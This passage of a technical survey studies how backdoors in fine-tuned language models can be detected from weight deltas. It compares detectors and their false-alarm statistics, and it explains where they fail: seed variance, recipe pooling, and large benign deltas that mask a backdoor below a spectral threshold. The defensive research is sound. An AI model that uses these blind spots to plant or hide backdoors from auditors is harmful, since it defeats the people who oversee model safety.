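| Base model and rank | Benign range | Backdoored range | Benign flagged | Backdoored caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, r = 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
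| Qwen2.5-1.5B, r = 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, r = 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, r = 16 | 0.578–0.632 | 0.573–0.642 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 19 |

At ranks 8 and 32 the two groups are still separate, so a new threshold for each rank would fix the problem, at least for these adapters. But the order of the ranks may be misleading, because Lelle's formula uses BA without the scaling factor α/r. With α fixed at 16, that factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. If the calculation left it out, the order is reversed for the true deltas, and the threshold would flag every benign adapter at rank 8 instead.

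At 7B, no threshold separates backdoored adapters from benign ones, because their ranges overlap almost completely. The AUC fell to 0.645, and 11 of the 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest-scoring benign one. The best of the 19 statistics, the mean of d over the MLP matrices, reached an AUC of only 0.697. At a threshold that flagged no benign adapters, it caught 9 of the 19 backdoored ones.

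Weaker backdoors can't explain the failure. Many of the 7B adapters were trained on fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B ones, but 15 were enough to make a 7B backdoor work 96% of the time. Those adapters had the same mean score as the benign ones, 0.613. At 1.5B, 15 examples produced a backdoor that worked only 31% of the time but still raised the mean score by 3.5%.

The seed had a much larger effect at 7B:

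| Seed | Range over benign and backdoored 7B adapters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573–0.600 |
| 2 | 0.614–0.638 |
| 42 | 0.623–0.642 |

Every adapter with seed 1 scored below every adapter with seed 2 or 42, whether or not it had a backdoor. For a single seed, scores varied by at most 0.027 as the number of poisoned examples changed. Scores from different seeds differed by as much as 0.064 at the same number of poisoned examples.

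Lelle summarises the change as a signal-to-noise ratio, the average shift caused by poisoning divided by the standard deviation of the benign scores:

| Base model | Average shift | Benign standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.046 | 0.011 | about 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0053 | 0.021 | about 0.26 |

If benign and backdoored scores were both normally distributed with the benign standard deviation, a ratio of 4.2 would give an AUC above 0.99 and a ratio of 0.26 would give 0.57. Even the small shift at 7B may not be entirely due to poisoning, because seed 42 gave the highest scores and was used for nine of the 19 backdoored adapters but only one of the four benign ones.

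On a third base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the standard deviation of d had an AUC of only 0.56, but the mean of d perfectly separated three benign adapters from three backdoored ones, with a gap of 1.1%. This separation is much weaker evidence than the original result. With three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank every backdoored adapter above every benign one by chance 1 time in 20, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

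### Why the seed changes an adapter so much

Lelle attributes the variation at 7B to how each adapter was initialised. The same seed also controlled the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Initialisation is still a plausible cause, because LoRA software usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Every row of BA is a combination of the r rows of A, and A often changes little during training. Adapters trained with different seeds can therefore store the same skill in different directions.

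*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters that predict brain activity, using one recipe and 15 seeds. The weight deltas from two seeds were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

*The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) compared adapters for a model that examines microscope images of tissue. Changing the training data but keeping the seed gave relative differences of 0.21–0.39. Changing only the seed gave 1.08–1.10, roughly three to five times as much. If an auditor subtracted one adapter from another trained with a different seed, most of the difference would come from the seed. The paper concludes that the distance between seeds is not a valid noise floor for comparing adapters.

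Norms were more stable in that study. Changing how the training images were selected altered the total norm by 1–7%, although in two of the four data splits a new seed altered it at least as much. Lelle's poisoned examples shifted the 1.5B model's statistic by 4.4%, also within that range.

Random initialisation does not explain why the seed mattered more at 7B than at 1.5B. Lelle tested only one 7B model, so the failure could be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

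### Why more benign models raise the threshold

Lelle set the threshold at the highest benign score, so adding another benign adapter can raise it but never lower it. A new benign adapter from the same population as the auditor's n adapters has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them. With four adapters, the expected false-positive rate is therefore 20%, even though the rate on those four is zero by construction. Lowering the expected rate to 1% would take 99 benign adapters.

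Calibrating on more benign adapters would raise the threshold, so the detector would miss more backdoors. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 above. By this estimate, calibrating on 100 benign adapters at 7B would raise the threshold to about 0.666, above the score of every backdoored adapter in the test. At 1.5B the threshold would rise to about 1.071, which would still catch most of the backdoored adapters but miss the weakest.

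The extra adapters would still help the auditor measure how often the detector raises false alarms. The auditor could also set the threshold at a fixed percentile, whose value would stabilize as the collection grew. At 7B, however, any percentile that let most benign adapters pass without being flagged would also let most backdoored ones pass.

Khilar had the same problem in the other direction. One version of that detector ignored any part of the network whose delta norm was below 0.8 times the lowest benign value. Each new benign model could only lower this limit, so collecting more data made the rule looser. The rule also failed completely on models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because their deltas were below the limit everywhere.

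### Scoring every token against benign pairs

Khilar's final detector looks for the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain word, the early matrices that read that word should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The detector scores every token in the vocabulary as follows:

1. Run the base model on the token k after five neutral sentence openings, and average the input that reaches layer l. Call this vector x_l[k].
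2. Subtract the delta of a benign reference fine-tune from the suspect's delta, matrix by matrix. Call the difference D.
3. Multiply each D by x_l[k] and average the lengths of the results. This gives the token's salience:

$$
\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\bigl\lVert D_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\bigr\rVert
$$

4. Compute the same salience for every pair of benign fine-tunes. Five models make ten pairs. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation s for each token and convert the suspect's salience to a standard score:

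$$
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}
$$

5. Keep each token's highest z over all the sites scanned.

𝓜_l is the set of matrices at one site, either the query, key and value matrices of a layer or its MLP input matrices. The scan covers ten sites in layers 0 to 8. A lower limit on s stops tokens with almost no benign variation from getting very high scores. After a filter removes punctuation and short fragments, the token with the highest score is the candidate trigger word. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the detector compares the model's maximum score with the highest score from benign models not used in steps 2 and 4.

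Raw salience is not enough because it mostly reflects the base model. Fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same directions, and some tokens align with those directions far more closely than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated benign fine-tunes, so the scores of one could predict about 61% of the variance in the other's.

Suppose one token has a salience of 9 in the suspect, and benign pairs give it a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another has a salience of 3, with a benign mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The raw ranking puts the first token on top, but its standardised score (z) is only 0.4, while the second token's is 5. In three cases where Khilar tried both rankings on the same weights, he found a trigger token every time with standardised scores and never with raw scores.

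The benign models did not need to share a task with the suspect model. With standardisation, the detector ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

### Two false alarms from a lower learning rate

Khilar's early tests produced no false positives, but their benign models all shared the same training recipe. In a later test on six benign models, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

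A smaller delta looks more suspicious because step 2 subtracts the reference model's delta from the suspect's. If the suspect's delta were zero, the difference would be the whole reference delta with its sign reversed. In the benign pairs, both deltas are full-size, so the changes they share largely cancel.

For example, suppose that fine-tuning normally changes a model's response to some token by about 10, and the seed adds or subtracts 1. A model trained at the full learning rate might then have a change of 11 and the reference a change of 9, a difference of 2. Training at a quarter of that rate, which cut the delta norm to about 29%, would reduce the 11 to 3.2. The difference from the reference would then be 5.8, almost three times the largest difference between two ordinary models. The token would stand out only because benign fine-tuning normally changes the model's response to it.

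Khilar fixed this by multiplying each delta by a constant so that its norm at each site matched the benign median. In the example, this turns 3.2 back into 11 and the difference back into 2. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six benign models and still flagged every backdoored model among 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

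Six models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since zero false alarms out of six is consistent with a true rate as high as 39%. A slightly higher threshold would have cleared the two benign models and still caught every backdoored SmolLM2, because the weakest of those scored 2.2 times the threshold. The margin was smaller for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the weakest backdoored model scored 1.34 times the threshold. That threshold came from a single benign model, so the next similar benign model would have an even chance of exceeding it.

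Rescaling may also work less well on files from a hub. Khilar trained in 32-bit precision, but in a BF16 file the rounding errors would be about as large as such small deltas, and rescaling would enlarge both.

### Noisy sites that also carry the signal

The detector takes the maximum score over several sites, but some sites score much higher than others even in benign models. Khilar found benign ceilings from 0.9 to 14.7, a 16-fold difference. A noisy site with no information about the trigger can therefore outscore an informative one. In one model with a backdoor in its later layers, a scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, while a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it.

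Khilar tried the obvious fix of dividing each site's score by its benign ceiling. Results improved for none of the nine types of suspect and got worse for six. Recovery of ordinary backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, and for backdoored models trained at other learning rates it fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2.

The repair failed because the noisiest sites were also the most informative. Benign ceilings for MLP sites averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8, where most of the signal was, and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. The noise and the trigger's effect are both larger at sites that fine-tuning changes more. Dividing by the ceiling reduces a trigger score of 20 to 1.4 at a site with a ceiling of 14.7, but raises a meaningless score of 1.5 to 1.7 at a site with a ceiling of 0.9.

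The ceilings were also hard to estimate. Two benign models gave values at the same site that differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. An auditor with a handful of benign fine-tunes would be dividing by a ceiling that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### What each remedy discards

Rescaling, using reference models trained with the suspect model's recipe, and combining features correct different kinds of mismatch. None of these methods stops an attacker who knows the detector from training a model to evade it.

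| Remedy | What it can correct | What it discards | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale each delta to the benign median norm | a different learning rate | the size of the change at each site | a few benign fine-tunes of the same base |
| Train benign references with the suspect's recipe | any known difference in settings | changes that a backdoor shares with benign training | the recipe and the computing time |
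| Combine several features | dependence on one statistic | the directions of the delta, if the features are summaries | many labelled models for each base |

Rescaling at every site would destroy Lelle's evidence, because all the adapters would end up with the same 196 norms and the standard deviation of d would be identical for benign and backdoored ones. Dividing the whole adapter by a single number preserves the ratios between matrices. One such ratio, the mean d in attention divided by the mean d in the MLPs, had an AUC of 0.992 at 1.5B but only 0.526 at 7B. A uniform change in delta size can't affect this ratio, so removing the effect of overall size does not solve the problem of the seed.

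Rescaling discards the size of a weight delta, and how much that matters depends on the auditor's question. In Paul's adapters, the norms did not indicate the training objective, but they rose with the number of training steps in almost every matrix. Rescaling would therefore mostly remove information about the amount of training. It would also remove a clue to severity, because among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, those with larger norms complied with more harmful requests (rank correlation of about 0.99).

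References trained with the same recipe preserve the size of the delta, but they don't remove the effect of the seed. Lelle's benign 7B adapters had the same recipe as the backdoored ones, and the detector still failed. Lelle suggests measuring differences from a benign baseline averaged over several seeds, but for a single statistic that would subtract the same number from every score and leave the AUC at 0.645. Matching the suspect's seed could help more, but uploaders rarely publish it.

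Comparing a model with reference fine-tunes also hides any part of a backdoor that resembles ordinary training. A trigger token gets a low z-score if benign fine-tunes already change the model's response to it by large and variable amounts. Khilar notes that the statistic is least effective at identifying triggers made of common tokens.

A related method shows what references can achieve when the auditor knows what to look for. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained reference models to comply with harmful requests, refuse them or do ordinary tasks. They averaged the deltas into a harmful prototype μ_C and a non-harmful one μ_N, then fitted each suspect's delta as a mixture of the two:

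$$
\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}
$$

The weights γ_C and γ_N can't be negative. Doubling the delta doubles both weights and leaves the score s_H unchanged, so the method needs no separate rescaling step. The method's AUC was 0.91–1.00 in four kinds of test, versus 0.64–0.74 for the norm alone. Four to eight references per objective worked nearly as well as 16. The ranking of the scores also stayed the same when Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, training length or adapter rank.

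This does not carry over directly to backdoors. An auditor can train a model to comply with harmful requests in general, but can't make a prototype for an unknown trigger and response. The score also ignores any part of the delta that neither prototype covers, which could include an unfamiliar backdoor.

Combining features helps when the best one differs between base models. The 20-feature classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues relied most on the value matrix for Qwen, on the query, key and output matrices for Llama, and on the query and value matrices for Gemma. But it needed 500 labelled adapters for each base model, and a classifier like this can still reverse its ranking on a training method missing from its calibration set. Its features describe singular values and the distribution of entries but not which directions changed, and Khilar's method depends on those directions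 to identify a trigger word.

Lelle proposes combining the norms of different kinds of matrix to recover the signal at 7B, but has not tested this. A test would need many more adapters, because with 196 norms and only 23 adapters, a linear classifier could almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were random.

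## The false-alarm rate a hub-wide scan must expect

None of the false-positive rates from published tests is the rate for a whole hub, because that rate also depends on how common each recipe is among the uploads. If a share w_r of benign models has recipe r, and the detector flags a fraction f_r of them, the overall rate is

$$
f=\sum_r w_r f_r
$$

Suppose a threshold flags 1% of benign models trained with the intended recipe and all of those trained with another recipe, as the rank-16 threshold in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* did with rank-32 adapters. If 10% of uploads use the other recipe, the overall false-alarm rate is 10.9%. If only 1% do, the rate is 2.0%, twice what was intended. To calculate the overall rate, an auditor would need to know each recipe's share of uploads, w_r, and its false-alarm rate, f_r. A small test gives only a rough estimate of even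 one f_r.

### What a test without false alarms supports

If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independent benign models all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$
f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}
$$

| Benign models, none flagged | 95% upper limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Lelle's adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| 6 | 39% | Khilar's models after rescaling |
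| 50 | 5.8% | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, one base model |
| 150 | 2.0% | the same detector, if all three base models have the same rate |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% | none of the tests above |

The limit is close to 3/n, so supporting a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign models. PADBench has only 5,900.

The formula assumes the models are independent, but models that share a recipe are not. For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew all 50 benign test adapters from four datasets. If a quirk of one dataset can push all its adapters over the threshold, the 50 adapters carry less information than 50 unrelated uploads. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of adapters per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 12.5 and ρ = 0.1, the 50 adapters count as 23, and the upper limit rises from 5.8% to 12%. If the adapters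 in a group always pass or fail together, the 50 count as four and the limit is 53%. We can't estimate ρ from this test because the detector flagged none of the adapters.

The same clustering makes the number of false alarms on a hub less predictable. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 independent benign models would produce an average of 1,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 30. If the models came in batches of 100 from the same script, and each batch passed or failed as a whole, the standard deviation would be about 310.

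Tests on other people's models are rarer, and their results are worse. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a detector for backdoors that rewrite a few neurons in a model's last MLP layer. It examines weights rather than deltas, so it needs no base model. The clean models were public pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled checkpoints. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models in the test set and flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, or 9.7%. With so few clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 23%. The cut-off was a predicted probability of 0.5, which makes sense when half the models have been edited. An auditor scanning a hub would choose a stricter cut-off and miss more edits.

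### Ranking a suspect among the references

An auditor can set a threshold without assuming that benign scores follow a bell curve. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a method that uses only the suspect's rank among benign references. If high scores are suspicious, and the suspect has score s while the n references have scores s₁ to sₙ, the conformal p-value is

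$$
p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}
$$

The references must be models that were not used to fit the detector. A suspect that outscores all 99 references by any margin gets p = 0.01. With n references, the p-value can't be below 1/(n + 1).

Flagging every model with p ≤ 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of at most 1% on average over all the reference sets an auditor might have drawn. A real auditor has only one set, and the rate for that set may be higher. With 99 references, one auditor in 20 would have a true rate above 3%. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises the p-values so that the 1% limit holds for a chosen share of auditors, such as 95%, but the detector then misses more outliers.

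Sharing a reference set also makes the p-values of different suspects correlated, since an unlucky set affects them all. With n references, the correlation between any two benign suspects' p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates across many suspects. Suppose an auditor uses Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test, to check whether a batch of uploads contains any outlier. With large samples and three times as many suspects as references, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

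The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false, remains valid on average despite this dependence. To keep that share below α among m suspects, it flags the k most suspicious models if the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 models contain backdoors, and that the auditor will accept one false flag for every true one. The procedure would then flag 20 models, each with a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and p-values that small require at least 9,999 benign references. If the auditor will accept only one false flag in ten, the scan needs about 91,000 references. Both figures assume that every backdoored model scores higher than all the references. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has only about 3,000 listed fine-tunes that could serve as references.

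### When backdoors are rare

Precision, the share of flagged models that really are backdoored, depends on three numbers. Write π for the share of models with a backdoor, t for the share of those that the detector catches, and f for the false-positive rate:

$$
\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}
$$

With 10 backdoored models among 100,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 1,000 benign models. Even if it catches all ten backdoors, precision is about 1%. The table gives the precision at other rates, again assuming the detector catches every backdoor.

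| False-positive rate | Benign models flagged | Precision, 10 backdoored | Precision, 100 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 91% |

People judging such a test tend to overlook π, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this point to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do. Research on industrial control rooms suggested that most operators will have stopped trusting an alarm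 by the time half its warnings are false.

Scanners for malicious code in model files show the effect on a real hub. Files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands when a user loads the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested several scanners that search files for dangerous functions. On a benchmark of 84 malicious and 252 benign files, PickleScan caught 79 of the malicious files and flagged 16 benign ones, for a precision of 83%. They then ran all the file scanners on 10,000 uploads. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious, a precision of 1.4%. PickleScan's precision was high on the benchmark mostly because a quarter of the files were malicious. With the same error rates and eight malicious files in 10,000, its precision would be about 1.2%.

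### How many backdoored models there are

Nobody knows π for backdoors in weights. Scans of hubs have looked for malicious code or hidden payloads instead:

| Scan | Models covered | Malicious models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, uploads of March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
| MalHug, an earlier code scanner that Ali and Case cite | more than 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
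| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 650,000 |

The last scan, described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), covered every public model repository on Hugging Face. Its rate is so low partly because it concerned a narrower kind of attack. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of model files, and later altered the chat template, the text that wraps each prompt, so that the model printed the command to unpack the trojan. The effect is close to that of a backdoor, but the weights can be entirely benign, and a weight-based detector would then find nothing wrong.

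None of these rates can be used as an estimate of π. Planting code in a file is an old technique that needs no machine learning, while a weight backdoor benefits the attacker only if someone runs the model and the trigger appears. But a weight backdoor may leave no evidence until somebody uses the trigger, whereas a malicious command leaves evidence as soon as it runs.

The publicly known weight backdoors seem to be mostly demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a copy of the language model GPT-J-6B that researchers edited to assert a particular falsehood and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023. *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025) discusses BadSeek, which its maker trained to insert security holes into some of the code it writes. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, published five backdoored models on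 Hugging Face for other researchers to study. These examples include no attackers' models, but that is weak evidence that none exist, since few people have looked and ordinary use would not expose them. The figure of 10 in 100,000 is therefore an assumption, about a quarter of the rate at which Ali and Case first found malicious code.

### How pooling recipes hides the signal

Lowering the false-positive rate means raising the threshold, and the cost depends on how much benign and backdoored scores overlap. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and let d be the distance between their means in standard deviations. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean flags 1% of benign models, and it catches a share

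$$
t=\Phi(d-2.33)
$$

of backdoored ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lelle's statistic had d = 4.2 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B.

| False-positive rate | Threshold, standard deviations above the benign mean | Caught, d = 4.2 | Caught, d = 0.26 | Precision, d = 4.2, 10 backdoored in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 87% | 0.2% | 8% |
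| 0.01% | 3.72 | 68% | 0.03% | 41% |

The bottom row looks usable for the smaller model, but it depends on the shape of the benign distribution almost four standard deviations out, and four benign adapters are too few to estimate that. It also applies to only one recipe.

Pooling recipes adds their differences to the benign spread. If scores vary with standard deviation s within a recipe and the recipes' means vary with standard deviation b, the pooled standard deviation is √(s² + b²), while a backdoor shifts the score by the same amount as before. In Lelle's 1.5B experiment the benign mean was about 1.04, s was 0.011, and a backdoor added 0.046. The statistic should be roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a modest variation in learning rates between uploaders would have a large effect:

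| Spread of learning rates (standard deviation) | Pooled standard deviation | d | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.011 | 4.2 | 97% |
| 2% | 0.024 | 2.0 | 35% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.87 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.104 | 0.44 | 3% |

Uploaders' learning rates, which affect delta size, often differ by a factor of two or more. A detector that depends directly on delta size would therefore be almost useless on models from many uploaders at any tolerable false-positive rate. A detector whose features ignore size would be less affected, but other differences between recipes, such as rank, would still make its scores vary more across benign fine-tunes.

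### Scanning many matrices at once

A fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B has 224 layer deltas. If an auditor tests each one at a false-positive rate of 1% and the results are independent, the chance that a benign model triggers at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99²²⁴, or 89%. Deltas from the same model tend to be large or small together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be many times the intended 1%.

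Dividing the permitted rate by 224 solves the problem in theory, but with conformal p-values, a rate of 1% would then require 22,399 references. A scan needs only 99 if it gives each model a single score, the maximum over all its matrices, and compares that score with the maxima of the benign references. This works however the matrices are correlated. The drawback, as with the sites in Khilar's detector, is that a backdoor in a matrix that usually scores low has to outscore the highest-scoring benign matrices.

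The problem is worse for detectors that examine single neurons. The last MLP layer of one model that Zeng and colleagues attacked has more than 12,000 neurons, and the largest of 12,000 independent normal values is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Almost every benign model will therefore have a neuron that looks extreme in isolation. Two of Zeng and colleagues' features used the most extreme score in the whole layer. They had AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.78, and one of them flagged 14 of the 31 clean models. Three features that examined only the neuron with the largest output weights did better, with AUCs of 0.86–0.94.

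### Setting a threshold for each recipe

An auditor could avoid pooling by setting a separate threshold for each recipe. Lelle argues that this is practical for rank, which an adapter's configuration file states, but every further setting multiplies the number of thresholds needed. For example, four ranks, three choices of adapted matrices and five learning rates make 60 combinations. With 99 references for each, the auditor would have to train 5,940 benign adapters for every base model. A detector like that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would also require backdoored adapters.

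An auditor who doesn't know which recipe produced an adapter could use the highest threshold among the plausible recipes, which keeps the false-positive rate low for all of them. For Lelle's 1.5B adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, that threshold is 1.281, the highest benign score at rank 32. None of the ten benign adapters exceeds it, but neither do any of the 33 backdoored adapters at ranks 8 and 16, so the detector catches only the three backdoored adapters at rank 32.

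Clearing a suspect because it resembles benign models of some recipe has the same weakness. A backdoored rank-16 adapter with a score of 1.10 is suspicious among rank-16 adapters, but that score would be unusually low for rank 32. An attacker can also choose the recipe, so a rule that clears any model resembling benign models from one of many recipes gives the attacker many ways to avoid detection.

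Weighting the references can help if they cover the right recipes in the wrong proportions, but it can't make up for a recipe they lack. Conformal p-values require the suspect and the references to be exchangeable, which roughly means that a benign suspect could have come from the same draw as the references. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on designing molecules and other objects with statistical guarantees, points to extensions that use weights to handle a known kind of mismatch. For example, if rank-8 adapters make up 20% of uploads but only 5% of the references, each rank-8 reference should count about four times as much as it would unweighted.

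### Using a flag as a first screen

A flag multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by t/f. If a detector catches 97% of backdoors at a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds by 97 and raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That probability is far too low to justify removing a model or accusing its uploader, but the scan narrows 100,000 models to about 1,000 and keeps nearly all the backdoored ones. With d = 0.26, the factor is only 1.9, so the auditor would do almost as well by choosing models at random.

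The benefit of the first screen then depends on a second test using different evidence. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows why more weight evidence may not be enough. A rule based on weight differences flagged both a benign LoRA fine-tune and a backdoored one. Their largest outliers were 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations from the norm, and both had changes in 196 matrices. Tanveer's full scanner also runs the model and looks for commands in its output. It labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" and reserved "backdoored" for models that produced a recognisable malicious action. Four of five backdoored models got the stronger label, and none of the clean ones did. With only 17 clean models, the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate for that label is 16%. The true rate could be higher because Tanveer had refined the rule on these same models.

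A check that runs the model can transfer to other models more easily than a weight threshold. Lelle put varied phrases in front of ordinary prompts and measured how often the adapter gave the attacker's answer. The thresholds from the 1.5B model worked on the 7B model and on Llama without adjustment. When none of the phrases shared words with the trigger, the test still caught 83–87% of the backdoored 1.5B adapters. It flagged no benign adapters, but there were only four, and one of the test's two measures failed completely with a different trigger.

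If the weight scan also suggests a trigger word, the auditor has to test whether that word changes the model's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method, which ranks words by how strongly the model learned to recognise them during fine-tuning, placed the trigger as high for the control as for the backdoored model, even though the trigger changes only the backdoored model's behaviour.

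AI agents could do much of this follow-up. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, up to two hours to inspect each checkpoint. It identified 83 of the 114 backdoored models and wrongly reported a backdoor in 1 of the 103 clean ones, but reached no decision on the other 102. At those rates, if the first screen flagged 1,000 benign models and ten backdoored ones, the agent would report backdoors in about ten of the benign models and seven of the backdoored ones, after at most 2,020 hours of work. The rates may not hold, because the backdoored models in the test all had one kind of backdoor, and benign models that the first screen flags are probably more unusual than average.

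An auditor with less time can start with the most popular models. According to Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If popularity doesn't affect the scores, only about 144 of 1,000 false alarms would involve models with 200 or more downloads.

A hub needs to be equally careful in how it describes models that pass the scan. If the scan detects 97% of backdoors, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 330,000. If it detects 2%, the probability stays at about 1 in 10,000, and a "scanned" badge would give users unwarranted confidence.

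## Whether a large benign fine-tune hides a backdoor from diffing

Model diffing means comparing a fine-tune with a reference model, usually its base, to find what changed. A large benign change can make the norm and similar summaries insensitive to a backdoor, and it can make the backdoor's own directions too weak to pick out.

The delta's norm is the first measure to miss a backdoor. Suppose benign training gives a matrix a delta of norm n, and a backdoor adds a change of norm 0.1n at right angles to it. The total norm is n√(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005n. Benign norms in Khilar's SmolLM2 models varied by up to 5% even with a shared recipe, so a 0.5% increase is not evidence of a backdoor. But if the whole backdoor lies in one direction, that direction alone has about a tenth of the delta's norm, and an auditor who computes the singular values may find it near the top.

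### How strong a direction must be to stand out from noise

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out when an added direction becomes visible in a large random matrix. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 delta whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. Its Frobenius norm is 4,096σ, and its largest singular value is about 128σ. Now add a rank-one change of strength s, which turns one randomly chosen input pattern into one output pattern. The largest singular value becomes

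$$
\sigma_1\approx\begin{cases}128\sigma & \text{if } s\le 64\sigma\\[2pt] s+\dfrac{(64\sigma)^2}{s} & \text{if } s>64\sigma\end{cases}
$$

Above the threshold, the cosine between the strongest singular vector and the true direction is √(1 − (64σ/s)²).

| Strength of the added change | Share of the noise's norm | Largest singular value | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32σ | 0.8% | 128σ | 0 |
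| 64σ | 1.6% | 128σ | 0 |
| 96σ | 2.3% | 139σ | 0.75 |
| 128σ | 3.1% | 160σ | 0.87 |
| 256σ | 6.3% | 272σ | 0.97 |

A backdoor of up to 64σ leaves the largest singular value unchanged, and the corresponding singular vector carries no information about the backdoor. The formulas describe the limit of very large matrices, so the transition is slightly less sharp in a real matrix. For other shapes, the threshold is σ times the fourth root of the number of entries. In a 4,096 by 14,336 MLP matrix, that is 88σ, or 1.1% of the noise's norm.

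The threshold grows in proportion to the benign delta. If the delta is 1% of the base norm, a single direction must reach 0.016% to be detectable. If the delta is 10%, as in some companies' instruction-tuned models, the threshold is 0.16%. The complete deltas of Khilar's small fine-tunes were 0.06–0.11%, so one of them could go undetected in such a model even if it lay entirely in a single direction. Continued pretraining, which often changes the weights more, would raise the threshold further.

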